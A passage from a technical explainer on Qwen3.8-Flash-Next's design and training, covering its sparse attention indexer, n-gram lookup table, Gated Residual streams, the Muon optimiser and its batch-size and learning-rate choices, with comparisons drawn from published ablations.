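1. The indexer groups earlier tokens into blocks of four and averages their short keys, so that each block has one key.
2. It computes four short queries for the current token and multiplies each by the key of every complete block. It sets negative results to zero and adds up the four results to get the block's score.
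3. It selects the 512 blocks with the highest scores, which contain 2,048 tokens.
4. The layer adds any tokens in the last, incomplete block, at most three, and performs ordinary attention on this selection.

The layer uses the averaged keys only to find relevant blocks. As LMSYS explains, the final step uses the original keys and values of the selected tokens, so the layer doesn't lose the details of those tokens through averaging. Near the end of a 262,144-token input, it attends to less than 1% of the earlier tokens.

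Attention still takes more computation as the input gets longer. Only the final step's computation stops growing once the input exceeds the 2,048-token budget, although SemiAnalysis says this of attention as a whole. The indexer has to score every block, and beyond a few thousand tokens it accounts for most of the layer's computation. Its work grows with the square of the input length, as in full attention, but it has only a quarter as many keys to compare and each comparison takes much less computation. For an average token in a 262,144-token text, the indexer and the final step together take about 1 billion operations across the 12 layers, compared with 39 billion for full attention.

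Other developers have reduced the indexer's work by letting several layers share one selection. The Qwen team compared this with grouping tokens into blocks, using models with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Grouping cut the indexer's running time to a quarter and matched full attention on a long-text test. Sharing a selection between two attention layers cut the time to half and scored lower. The team attributes the lower score to the three Gated DeltaNet layers between successive attention layers, which make the attention layers' selections less similar.

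#### Training the indexer

The team pre-trained Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with full attention and switched to Qwen Sparse Attention only during continued pre-training. An untrained indexer would select blocks at random, so the team trained it in two stages.

In the first stage, called distillation, the team trained only the indexer and kept the rest of the model fixed. They recorded how much weight each full-attention layer gave to every earlier token, took the highest weight in each block of four tokens, and trained the indexer to produce the same distribution over blocks. This took 1,000 updates and about 2 billion tokens.

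Switching to the selected blocks immediately after this stage made the test models clearly worse. In the second stage, the team therefore trained the whole model and the indexer together, using only the selected blocks, for 8,000 updates and about 200 billion tokens. By the end, the loss was within about 0.0001 of a full-attention version's loss.

Test scores also held up. The version with sparse attention averaged 76.8 on eight general tests, compared with 75.9 for the version with full attention. On MRCR, which tests whether a model can find one of several near-identical items in a long conversation, sparse attention was about one point worse at 128,000 and 256,000 tokens. It scored higher on longer inputs, with 40.5 against 30.7 at 512,000 tokens and 26.4 against 20.7 at a million. But both versions did poorly at those lengths, which are far beyond the 256,000 tokens they were trained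 on.

#### Cheaper to serve, slightly cheaper to train

Qwen Sparse Attention helps mainly when the model is in use. At a million tokens, it is 7.6 times as fast as full attention in prefill, when the model processes its input, and 4.9 times as fast in decoding, when the model generates its answer token by token. The gains begin at about 64,000 tokens and grow with input length. These figures cover only the attention calculation, so the model as a whole speeds up by less.

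Alibaba also compared complete models, and NVIDIA reports that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next processed input 8.6 times as fast as Qwen3.7-Plus at a million tokens, with 90% of the input already cached. The speedup reflects both sparse attention and the model's smaller size, and the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

Qwen Sparse Attention could save training computation only in the final phase of continued pre-training. Using full attention for that phase would have taken roughly 2 × 10²² more operations, about as many as training the model on another 600 billion tokens of short text. If the whole run used 12 trillion tokens, which is only a guess, sparse attention reduced its computation by about 5%. If Alibaba calculated the one-ninth figure with the standard formula, that figure doesn't include this saving.

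## More capacity for little computation: lookup tables and a wider residual stream

The Qwen team added two other new components to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the n-gram embedding and Gated Residual, to make the model better while adding little computation per token. They could lower the training cost because a model that learns more from each token may need fewer tokens.

### How the n-gram embedding works

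Every language model starts with a small lookup table, which here has a row of 2,560 numbers for each token in the vocabulary. "York" gets the same row after "New" as after "Duke of", so the layers have to distinguish the two uses from context. The n-gram embedding is a second, much larger lookup table for sequences of two or three tokens, so "New York" can have its own numbers.

A vocabulary of 248,320 tokens allows about 62 billion pairs, far too many for one row each. The program therefore computes a row number with a hash function, a fixed formula that turns any sequence into a number within the size of the table. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*, use a simple one for pairs:

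row = (current token + previous token × vocabulary size) mod table size

Here "mod" means the remainder after division. Take a toy model with 1,000 tokens and a table of 5,003 rows. Token 412 followed by token 87 gives 412,087, which leaves a remainder of 1,841, so the pair uses row 1,841. Token 1 followed by token 841 uses the same row. This is a collision, and both pairs have to share the numbers learned for that row. A second table with 5,009 rows would separate them, because the remainders would be 1,349 and 1,841.

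Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses 16 hash functions for this reason. LMSYS describes the lookup for each token:

1. Eight hash functions take the current token and the one before it. Eight others take the current token and the two before it. Together they produce 16 row numbers.
2. The program fetches 16 rows of 160 numbers each and joins them into one list of 2,560.
3. Layer 2 multiplies this list by learned matrices to get a value and four keys, one for each of the four parallel streams that the model carries between layers.
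4. The layer compares each key with the current content of its stream. The result is a gate, a number that controls how much of the value enters that stream.
5. The layer multiplies the value by the gate, blends in a little from the preceding tokens, and adds the result to the stream.

The gate comes from Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, a study by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and Peking University. They compute it as

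gate = σ(norm(h) · norm(k) / √d)

where h is the content of the stream, k is the key and d is their length. The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The fetched numbers depend only on the last two or three tokens, so they can be wrong for the context, because of a collision or because a phrase has two meanings. In that case h and k should point in different directions, and the gate falls towards zero.

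### Why 51 billion parameters add almost no arithmetic

The lookup table has 20 million entries, according to the model card that SemiAnalysis cites. At 2,560 numbers per entry, that makes 51.2 billion parameters. Each token needs only 2,560 of them, and fetching them involves no multiplication. If they were ordinary weights that every token used, the forward pass would need about 102 billion extra operations per token, more than eight times as many as the 6 billion active parameters need.

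Almost all the arithmetic comes from the matrices that produce the keys and the value, which have about 33 million weights, or 0.5% of the active parameters. The backward pass takes similarly little computation because each token produces gradients only for the 16 rows it used.

The lookup table takes up about 95 GiB of memory at two bytes per parameter. GPU memory is expensive, so the program can keep the table in the host's memory, the ordinary memory of the computer that contains the GPUs. Reading from there is slow, but the row numbers depend only on the text, so the program can work them out before the model has computed anything. It fetches the rows while the GPU is working on layer 1. Experts can't be fetched early in this way, because the router can choose them only after the preceding layers have finished.

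LMSYS tested this with the model split across four Nvidia H200 GPUs. Moving the lookup table to host memory reduced the weights on each GPU from 84 to 60 GiB and changed the speed by less than 0.1%. In a test by Cheng and colleagues, a table of 100 billion parameters slowed their model by less than 3%.

Both tests measured a finished model. Training is harder because it also has to update the table. Cheng and colleagues split their table across the GPUs during training, so the GPUs had to exchange rows and corrections at every step. A FLOP count does not include this communication.

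### What the lookup table adds

In *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, the Qwen team compares models with and without a lookup table, each trained on 300 tokens per active parameter. Adding a table at layer 2 lowered the loss from 1.585 to 1.541 and raised the average score on nine tests from 45.44 to 47.94.

The table of phrases raised scores more in mathematics than on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, even though one might expect it to help mostly with facts. The gain was 4.8 points on each of the two mathematics tests and 1.9 points on MMLU. Cheng and colleagues also found gains in reasoning, and suggest that the lookup frees the early layers for other work. Without the lookup, a model needs several layers to combine the tokens of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into one person. In their experiment, layer 5 of a model with a lookup table most resembled layer 12 of a model without one.

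The position of the table hardly mattered in Qwen's tests. The team tried seven single layers, from the first to the 25th, and two combinations. The losses ranged only from 1.540 to 1.544, and the average scores from 46.6 to 47.9, which could be noise. In a shallower, 12-layer model, Cheng and colleagues found that layer 2 was best and that deeper positions worked less well. Qwen's team chose layer 2 because computing layer 1 gives the program time to fetch the rows.

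The team also varied the size of the table. The averages below are calculated from its results on nine tests, a slightly different set that has two Chinese exams instead of the coding tests:

| Entries, relative to the vocabulary | Loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No table | 1.585 | 50.2 |
| 20 times | 1.553 | 53.3 |
| 50 times | 1.541 | 53.6 |
| 100 times | 1.534 | 53.5 |
| 200 times | 1.526 | 53.3 |

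The loss keeps falling as the table grows, but nearly all of the improvement in scores comes with the smallest table. From 20 to 200 times the vocabulary, the average score is flat, though the Chinese exam C-Eval rose from 71.8 to 74.9 and MATH fell from 37.4 to 35.3. The table in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has about 80 times as many entries as the vocabulary, so it is in the range where the average no longer improves.

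Cheng and colleagues saw something similar when they enlarged their table from 5.7 to 18.5 billion parameters. The loss fell further, but some scores dropped, including those on both Python coding tests. They suspected that the larger table needed more training. Qwen's result makes this explanation less convincing, since Qwen's models trained on about four times as many tokens per active parameter and their scores still levelled off.

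### Lookup table or more experts?

A developer could also spend those parameters on more experts, which add little arithmetic too if the router still picks the same number for each token. The Qwen team tested this by removing experts to make room for the table, so that the total number of parameters stayed the same:

| Share of parameters in the lookup table | Loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|
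| None | 1.202 | 58.5 |
| 10% | 1.200 | 58.1 |
| 25% | 1.197 | 58.2 |
| 50% | 1.201 | 58.0 |

The loss is lowest at 25%, but the improvement is tiny, and the average scores, again from nine tests, are slightly worse with a table than without one. Qiu and colleagues conclude that lookup tables and experts add different kinds of capacity. For the final model, they added the table and kept all 512 experts.

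The title of a paper by Liu and colleagues at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, seems to contradict this by saying that scaling embeddings is better. But in their experiments, a lookup table beat extra experts only when the model already had so many experts that adding more brought little. The table also lost its advantage when it took up more than about half of the parameters. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next meets both conditions. Its main model has about 21 times as many parameters as it uses per token, well above the ratio of 12 at which Liu and colleagues successfully added a table to their smallest models. Its table holds 29% of the parameters, although SemiAnalysis puts the share at more than 40%.

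Cheng and colleagues found the lowest loss with 20 to 25% of the inactive parameters in the table, close to Qwen's optimum. The studies' results on test scores differ. Liu and colleagues trained two versions of a model with 68.5 billion parameters, one with 46% of its parameters in a lookup table and the other with experts instead. After 1.3 trillion tokens, the version with the table scored higher on nine of eleven tests, by 2.3 points on average. When Cheng and colleagues replaced 17 of 72 experts with a table, scores rose on every test they ran, including from 57.4 to 60.4 on MMLU.

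Training length could explain part of the difference. Cheng and colleagues trained on only about 70 tokens per active parameter, so the experts in their comparison may not have had time to learn the common phrases that a table stores directly. But Liu and colleagues trained for about as long as the Qwen team, relative to active parameters, and still found a gain. The number of experts doesn't explain everything either, because the model in the DeepSeek study had only seven times as many parameters as it used per token. The teams probably also had different baselines, and a table helps less when a model's experts already work well.

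The comparison without a fixed parameter budget is more relevant to the cost of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, because a lookup table in host memory doesn't take GPU space from the experts when the model is in use, and Alibaba measures cost in FLOPs rather than parameters.

### Why one residual stream limits a deep network

The list of numbers that a token carries from layer to layer is its residual stream. Each of a layer's two parts, called sublayers, normally adds its output to the stream instead of replacing it:

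new x = x + F(x)

Here x is the stream and F is the sublayer's computation. The addition gives corrections a direct path back through the network during training. Without that path, they tend to fade before reaching the early layers.

The drawback is that all the sublayers' outputs are added into one list. Most models use pre-norm, so each sublayer first rescales the stream to a standard size. If every sublayer adds an output of size 1 and the outputs are unrelated, the stream grows to about √96, or 9.8, after the 96 sublayers in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Rescaling then shrinks the first output to about a tenth of its original size. A late sublayer that uses this early information can't amplify it without amplifying everything else in the same positions.

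*Hyper-Connections* (2024), by Zhu, Huang and colleagues at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, describes another symptom. In deep pre-norm models, the inputs of neighbouring layers become very similar, so each additional layer contributes less. Rescaling after each addition instead of before reduces this problem but brings back the fading corrections.

### From Alternating Updates to Gated Residual

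A longer list would leave more room, but doubling its length would quadruple the arithmetic in many weight matrices. *Alternating Updates for Efficient Transformers* (Baykal, Cutler and colleagues, 2023) uses less computation by widening the stream while keeping the layers at their original width. Each layer predicts the new content of every part of the stream, computes only one part in full, and uses the result to correct the other predictions.

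The Qwen team tested a simpler version with several parallel streams. Each sublayer reads a weighted sum of the streams and writes its output to one of them, in rotation. With four streams, this adds four parameters per sublayer. This version lowered the loss by about 0.01 in a model with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active.

Hyper-Connections, ByteDance's design, makes the connections more flexible. A sublayer reads its input x from the streams R₁ to R₄, computes an output y, and updates every stream:

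Read: x = a₁R₁ + a₂R₂ + a₃R₃ + a₄R₄

Write: new Rᵢ = Mᵢ₁R₁ + Mᵢ₂R₂ + Mᵢ₃R₃ + Mᵢ₄R₄ + bᵢy

The numbers a determine how much the sublayer reads from each stream, and the numbers b determine how much it writes to each. The matrix M mixes the streams. In the static version, training fixes all these numbers. In the dynamic version, the model adjusts them for each token according to what the streams contain.

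Zhu and colleagues found no gain with a single stream. Four streams lowered the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model from 2.811 to 2.781, and eight were hardly better.

The mixing matrix can make training unstable because the streams pass through one matrix after another. If each enlarged the streams by 10%, 96 in a row would enlarge them about 9,400 times. *mHC*, a DeepSeek study (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), measured enlargement that peaked at 3,000 times in a model with 27 billion parameters, whose loss suddenly rose after about 12,000 updates.

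Their remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections or mHC, forces all entries of M to be zero or positive and every row and column to add up to one. Each new stream then starts as a weighted average of the old ones, and repeated averaging can't make numbers grow without limit. According to the machine-learning writer Raschka, DeepSeek has since used mHC with four streams in its V4-Pro and V4-Flash models.

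Four streams also increase memory traffic. Xie and colleagues calculate that an ordinary sublayer moves three lists of numbers per token to maintain its residual stream, while one with four streams and a mixing matrix moves about 34. Even after they optimised the software, mHC made training 6.7% slower.

#### How Gated Residual reads and writes

Gated Residual has no mixing matrix and controls the reading more finely. Each sublayer goes through these steps:

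1. It rescales each of the four streams separately. The rescaled streams are R̂₁ to R̂₄.
2. It computes a gate between 0 and 1 for every number in every stream, 10,240 gates in total: G = σ(W₂ · SiLU(W₁ · R̂ / 4)). Here R̂ is all four rescaled streams in one list, and SiLU is a smooth function that suppresses negative numbers. W₁ reduces the list to 320 numbers, and W₂ expands it again.
3. It multiplies each number by its gate and averages the streams: x = (G₁R̂₁ + G₂R̂₂ + G₃R̂₃ + G₄R̂₄) / 4.
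4. It computes its output y from x, as in any other model.
5. It adds the output to every stream: new Rᵢ = Rᵢ + sᵢy. The four numbers s₁ to s₄ are between 0 and 2 and also depend on the content of the streams.

In Hyper-Connections, a sublayer reads all 2,560 numbers of a stream with the same weight. Gated Residual lets it take some numbers from one stream and others from another. The team tried equally fine control over writing, but it barely helped, so the model writes to each stream with a single weight.

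The gates add a little computation. W₁ and W₂ have about 3.3 million weights each, and across 96 sublayers they total 0.6 billion, about a tenth of the model's active parameters. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next NVFP4*, a page for a compressed copy of the model, gives the same figure.

### How much the wider stream helps

The Qwen team compared four designs in models with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, trained on 560 billion tokens:

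| Design | Loss | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| One stream, pre-norm | 1.617 | 50.91 |
| mHC, static | 1.596 | 52.49 |
| mHC, dynamic | 1.594 | 54.47 |
| Gated Residual | 1.590 | 54.66 |

Most of the reduction in loss comes from having four streams. Letting the connections depend on the text lowers the loss by only another 0.002 but raises the average score by two points. The lookup table lowered the loss without changing the scores, so neither measure alone reliably shows how valuable a change is.

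Gated Residual scores higher than dynamic mHC on five tests and lower on four, and their averages differ by only 0.19 points. Qiu and colleagues call the two comparable at this scale and prefer Gated Residual because it moves less data and makes training more stable.

They also compared Gated Residual with Attention Residual, in which each sublayer uses attention to choose among the outputs of all earlier ones. Both designs reached a loss of 1.762 in a 28-layer model, and Attention Residual reached 1.758 with an extra gate. But Attention Residual needs the output of every earlier sublayer, while Gated Residual needs only four streams. A version of Attention Residual that uses fewer resources by adding up the outputs in groups had a higher loss than Gated Residual.

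Xie and colleagues at DeepSeek credit the mixing matrix with 0.022 of the total loss reduction of 0.027 from Hyper-Connections, while the Qwen team found no significant gain from it. The order in which the teams added the components probably explains the difference. Xie and colleagues added the mixing matrix first, when every sublayer still read from and wrote to all streams equally, so only the matrix could make the streams useful in different ways. The Qwen team added it last, when flexible reading and writing already did that.

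Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) found in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* that the mixing matrices often leave the streams almost unchanged after an early phase, which supports Qwen's choice. But they also found that one stream tends to carry most of the information, so a model with several streams can behave much like a model with one.

The streams in Qwen's models do seem to have different roles. Because the models have no mixing matrix, the team could trace each sublayer's input back to the sublayers that produced it. In each of five models, exactly one stream carried information over long distances, typically about 11 layers, while the other three mostly connected nearby layers. In a 20-layer model, the output of the first Gated DeltaNet layer made up 13.8% of the input to the attention sublayer in layer 15, compared with 2.0% in a model with one stream.

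### A shortcut that failed after post-training

The Qwen team tried to cut memory traffic during inference by letting each sublayer read only the two streams with the highest gates, since two of the four usually dominated. Pre-training loss and test scores hardly changed, but the model was clearly worse after post-training. Varying the restriction from layer to layer didn't help, so the team dropped the idea.

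This result also limits what the other ablations can prove, because most of them compare models that have only been pre-trained. The average scores for the lookup table and Gated Residual come from these comparisons.

*xHC* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) expands Hyper-Connections beyond four streams, which could make it easier to update only some of them. Qiu and colleagues kept four streams because more would need more memory. They stored the streams in an 8-bit format, which halves the data moved with almost no loss of quality. LMSYS rewrote the software that reads the streams. For small batches on an Nvidia B300, this halved the time for each read and made the whole model 7.6% faster at generating text.

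### Better learning instead of cheaper tokens

Gated Residual adds about a tenth to the cost of training on each token, so it lowers the total training cost only if the model reaches the same quality with noticeably less text.

Loss falls more and more slowly as training goes on, so late in a run even a small improvement takes many tokens. A design that lowers the loss slightly can therefore replace a lot of training. For example, Zhu and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active, on 500 billion tokens. With Hyper-Connections the model learned 1.8 times as fast, which suggests that it needed only about 280 billion tokens to match the version without them.

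The saving in the DeepSeek lookup study was much smaller. The model with the table took 46,000 updates to match the final loss that the model without it reached after 50,000, a saving of 8%. But Cheng and colleagues had removed experts to make room for the table. The Qwen team kept its experts, and its model's loss fell by 0.044, compared with 0.012 in the DeepSeek study, so Qwen's saving in tokens should be larger.

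Converting loss into tokens this way probably overstates the benefit of the lookup table. Enlarging the table from 20 to 200 times the vocabulary lowered the loss by 0.027, as much as Gated Residual did, but didn't improve the average score. More training text would normally have improved both. The conversion may understate the benefit of Gated Residual, since its scores improved more than expected from its drop in loss.

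The gains carried over to a larger model. In the production run, the two components together had lowered the loss by 0.058 after the first 276 billion tokens, though the advantage could have shrunk or grown by the end of training.

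## The Muon optimiser, larger batches and stable training

For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the Qwen team also replaced AdamW, its previous optimiser, with Muon for most of the weights, and refitted the batch size and learning rate. These changes have little effect on the cost of processing each token, but they could still lower the cost of training, because a model learns more from each token with a better optimiser and a stable run doesn't have to repeat any work.

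### How AdamW and Muon differ

The backward pass produces a gradient for every parameter, a number that measures how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased. The simplest optimiser multiplies each gradient by a small constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameter. This works poorly for language models because gradients differ enormously in size between parameters and vary somewhat from one batch of text to the next.

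AdamW, for years the standard optimiser for language models, deals with both problems by keeping two running averages for each parameter. One, m, averages its gradients, and the other, v, averages their squares:

new w = w − η × (m/√v + λw)

Here w is the parameter, η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero. If a parameter's gradient stays the same from batch to batch, m/√v is 1 or −1, whatever the gradient's size. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m is close to zero and the parameter hardly moves.

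AdamW does this for each parameter separately, although most parameters belong to matrices whose entries work together. Suppose the averaged gradient of a small matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It combines a change of strength 3, which affects inputs whose two numbers are equal, such as (1, 1), and a change of strength 1, which affects inputs whose numbers are opposite, such as (1, −1). With steady gradients, AdamW turns all four entries into 1. Multiplying that matrix by (1, −1) gives zero, so the weaker change disappears from the update. Muon instead sets both strengths to 1, which gives the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so both changes happen equally fast.

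Mathematicians call these strengths singular values, and setting them all to 1 is orthogonalisation.

### One step of Muon

Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, introduced the method. In the version that *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* describes, the program does the following with each weight matrix after every batch:

1. It multiplies the running total of past gradients by 0.95 and adds the new gradient. A batch's influence on this total, called the momentum, halves after about 14 updates. The program then looks slightly ahead by applying the same formula once more with the same gradient.
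2. It divides the result by the square root of the sum of all its squared entries, so that no singular value is larger than 1.
3. It orthogonalises this matrix, X, with eight rounds of Newton–Schulz iteration: new X = aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X.
4. It multiplies the result by 0.2 × √(longer side of the matrix).
5. It multiplies this by the learning rate and subtracts it from the weights.

Calculating the singular values exactly would be slow on a GPU, whereas Newton–Schulz iteration needs only matrix multiplications. Each round turns a singular value s into as + bs³ + cs⁵ and leaves everything else about the matrix unchanged. The original version of Muon uses a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. With these numbers, a singular value of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two. It then moves back and forth between about 0.7 and 1.1, because the coefficients favour speed over accuracy.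 A singular value of 0.001 reaches only 0.47 after five rounds. The Qwen team varies the coefficients from round to round to keep the largest error as small as possible for a given number of rounds.

Developers disagree about how many rounds are worthwhile. The Qwen team chose eight because this made spikes in the gradients smaller and rarer in its stress tests. The Chinese company Moonshot AI found that ten rounds gave a more accurate result than five but didn't produce a better model (Liu, Su and colleagues, *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, 2025). An Nvidia team used 16 (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, 2026). The right number depends on how small the singular values get during training. Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar tracked this in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters (*Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, 2026).

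The rescaling in step 4 comes from Moonshot. After orthogonalisation, the typical size of an entry is 1 divided by the square root of the matrix's longer side, or about 0.02 in a 2,560 × 640 expert matrix. The rescaling brings it to 0.2 for a matrix of any shape. This is close to the size of AdamW's updates, so both optimisers can use the same learning rate. Liu and colleagues also added weight decay to Muon. Without weight decay, an 800-million-parameter model learned faster at first, but some of its weights grew too large.

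### Which weights stay on AdamW

The Qwen team uses Muon for the matrices in the attention and Gated DeltaNet layers, the experts, and the matrices that produce keys and values from the n-gram lookup. Together these hold most of the model's parameters. The team kept AdamW, or the closely related Adam, for the rest:

- The vocabulary matrices and the n-gram table. Orthogonalising tables of this size would be impractical, and a lookup table doesn't combine its rows the way an ordinary weight matrix does.
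- The routers. Muon made them unstable early in training and brought no significant gain later. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a router's outputs are scores for separate experts, so they share no structure that orthogonalisation could use.
- The two gate matrices in Gated Residual, which did better with AdamW. These are 32 times as long as they are wide, and the team suspects that this shape is the reason.
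- The output gates of the attention and Gated DeltaNet layers, where AdamW was as good as Muon or slightly better.

Some matrices also need splitting before Muon can use them, because the training software stores several matrices side by side as one for efficiency. For example, it stores the first two of an expert's three matrices as a single 2,560 × 1,280 matrix. Orthogonalising the combined matrix would force the two halves' updates to be perpendicular to each other, although the halves do different jobs. The rescaling can also go wrong, because it depends on the matrix's shape.

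The team therefore splits the gradient, orthogonalises each part and recombines the results. Splitting the attention and Gated DeltaNet matrices into their individual heads improved both loss and test scores. Splitting the expert matrices raised test scores slightly but left the loss unchanged.

### What Muon costs

Muon adds little arithmetic in large-scale training, around 1 to 2% for a model of this size by the estimate above. It seems to slow training by a similar amount. When NVIDIA trained Kimi K2, Moonshot's trillion-parameter model, on 256 of its GB300 chips, the number of operations per second that went into the model itself was 2% lower with Muon than with AdamW. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B on eight chips, it was 4% lower. Muon also saves some memory, because it keeps one running average per parameter instead of two.

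The overhead stays this low only with large batches and well-optimised software. A Muon update takes the same amount of work whether the batch contains thousands of tokens or millions. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) trained two tiny language models on a single GPU with just 4,096 tokens per update and a basic version of Muon. The optimiser took more than half of the training time. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on the same data, but AdamW was slightly ahead after the same amount of time. The batches in Qwen's experiments are at least a thousand times as large, so this result is weak evidence about the speed of Qwen's runs, but it shows that an optimiser can save tokens without saving chip time.

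At Qwen's scale, the harder problem is dividing the work among GPUs. AdamW updates each number separately, so a developer can split a matrix between chips at any point, but Muon needs the whole matrix. The Qwen team's software, Canzona, assigns complete matrices to chips and balances the load by the estimated computation needed to orthogonalise them, so that no chip has to wait long for the others. Other developers have made the iteration faster. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, for example, describes a version that works on a smaller square matrix and cuts the optimiser's time by up to half in models the size of Kimi K2.

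### How much training Muon saves

Qiu and colleagues compare Muon with AdamW only for stability. They don't report how much Muon would lower the loss, or reduce the number of tokens needed, with everything else unchanged. Other groups' estimates of the token saving range from about a tenth to half.

The early results were the most favourable. Jordan and colleagues reported that Muon was over 30% more efficient with data and slowed training by less than 3%. Liu and colleagues at Moonshot trained models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that Muon needed 52% of AdamW's FLOPs to reach the same loss. *Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* (2025) gives a similar figure, 48 to 52%.

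Moonshot also trained two versions of a larger model, with 2.24 billion of its 15.29 billion parameters active. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the Muon version scored 37.2 on the coding test HumanEval and 19.8 on MATH, compared with 29.3 and 16.1 for the AdamW version. The two were almost equal on MMLU, and the AdamW version was two points ahead on the reasoning test BBH.

A later Stanford study, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller advantage. It tuned AdamW and ten other optimisers separately, and found that many earlier comparisons had used a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe for a small model, correcting the learning rate alone made AdamW twice as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were up to 1.4 times as fast for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion,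 which saves about 9% of the tokens.

Moonshot tuned AdamW for its comparison, so a weak baseline may not explain all of Muon's advantage. But its fitted curves also suggest that the advantage shrinks with scale. Loss falls in proportion to C^−0.054 with AdamW and C^−0.052 with Muon, where C is the training computation, so the gap slowly narrows as C grows. The exponents are so close that rounding could account for part of the narrowing.

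The decline may be fixable. In a follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), the same group replaced weight decay with a rule that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon again gained about 10%, while the modified version gained 20 to 30%. The modified version's lead grew with longer training. Qiu and colleagues do not mention using this rule.

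Nvidia ran the experiments closest in scale to Qwen's. Khona and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 3 trillion tokens. With the same batch size, Muon averaged 82.5 in mathematics and AdamW 79.7, while both scored 62.2 in coding. They also trained a model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, on 1 trillion tokens, using batches twice as large for Muon as for AdamW. Muon scored 4.5 points higher than AdamW in coding but 3.3 points lower in mathematics. They also tested another optimiser, KL-SOAP, which reached a slightly lower loss than Muon but needs much more memory.

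Halving the computation therefore looks too optimistic for a model as large as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. A saving of 10 to 20% would fit the later studies better, though the most careful comparison covers only models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on far fewer tokens per parameter than Alibaba uses.

### Refitting the batch size and learning rate

The batch size is the number of tokens the program processes before each update. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, so the optimiser can safely take larger steps. A common rule is to raise the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. Beyond a certain size, extra tokens hardly improve the gradient, and the model would learn more if the program used them for another update.

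Muon seems to cope with large batches better than AdamW. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Shah, Polloreno and colleagues, 2025) found that Muon kept its advantage in data efficiency even at very large batch sizes. Large batches are also useful for sparse models like Qwen's, because an average expert receives only about 490,000 tokens from a batch of 25.2 million.

The Qwen team chose batch size and learning rate with a formula fitted to its earlier models. Refitted for the new architecture and optimiser, the formula gave much larger batches and higher learning rates. The team then tested the two predictions separately.

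For the batch size, it used a small model with 10.8 billion parameters, 0.89 billion of them active, and trained it on 4 trillion tokens:

| Batch size | Updates (calculated) | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12.6 million (old recipe) | 317,000 | 1.5774 |
| 25.2 million (new formula) | 159,000 | 1.5702 |
| 37.7 million | 106,000 | 1.5707 |

Doubling the batch size lowered the loss by 0.0072 with half as many updates. Increasing it further made no significant difference. Each run used the learning rate that the formula gives for its batch size, so the improvement comes from changing the batch size and learning rate together.

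For the learning rate, the team used a model with 156 billion parameters, 7 billion of them active, and 419 billion tokens:

| Setting | Batch size | Learning rate | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New formula | 8.4 million | 0.00176 | 60.55 |
| Lower learning rate | 8.4 million | 0.00124 | 59.14 |
| Higher learning rate | 8.4 million | 0.00249 | 60.10 |
| Larger batch | 10.5 million | 0.00201 | 60.06 |
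| Qwen3.5 recipe | 4.2 million | 0.00068 | 56.41 |

The final losses of the first four runs differed by at most 0.0007, yet their average scores differed by up to 1.4 points, which suggests how noisy these tests are. The Qwen3.5 recipe's final loss was 0.0078 higher than the new formula's, a much larger gap, and it scored lower on all seven tests.

The gap of four points measures how much the new design would lose with the old recipe, not how much Alibaba improved on the training of its earlier models. The Qwen team developed the old recipe for a different architecture and for AdamW, and it may have suited them well. Part of the gain may also fade in longer training, since this model was trained on only about 60 tokens per active parameter.

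### Fewer updates are not fewer FLOPs

The standard formula doesn't include the number of updates, so all three runs on 4 trillion tokens use the same number of FLOPs. Fewer updates mainly save time. The chips have to exchange gradients at every update, so with fewer updates they spend less time waiting. A larger batch also lets more chips work at once. If a developer doubles both the batch size and the number of chips, the run can finish in about half the time with roughly the same number of GPU-hours.

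The lower loss in the 4-trillion-token test is a separate gain, which could save tokens and therefore FLOPs.

#### Dropping batch-size warmup

Batch-size warmup means starting with small batches and gradually enlarging them. Early in training, a small batch is enough to estimate which way the parameters should move, so a large one wastes tokens. Training also tends to be more stable with small batches and a lower learning rate.

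The Qwen team tested batch-size warmup on the small model, starting with batches of 6.3 million tokens and raising the size in three steps, reaching 25.2 million after 524 billion tokens. If the three smaller sizes each covered a third of those tokens, this part of training took about 51,000 updates, compared with about 21,000 at the full batch size. The extra updates match the 18.8% increase over the whole run mentioned earlier.

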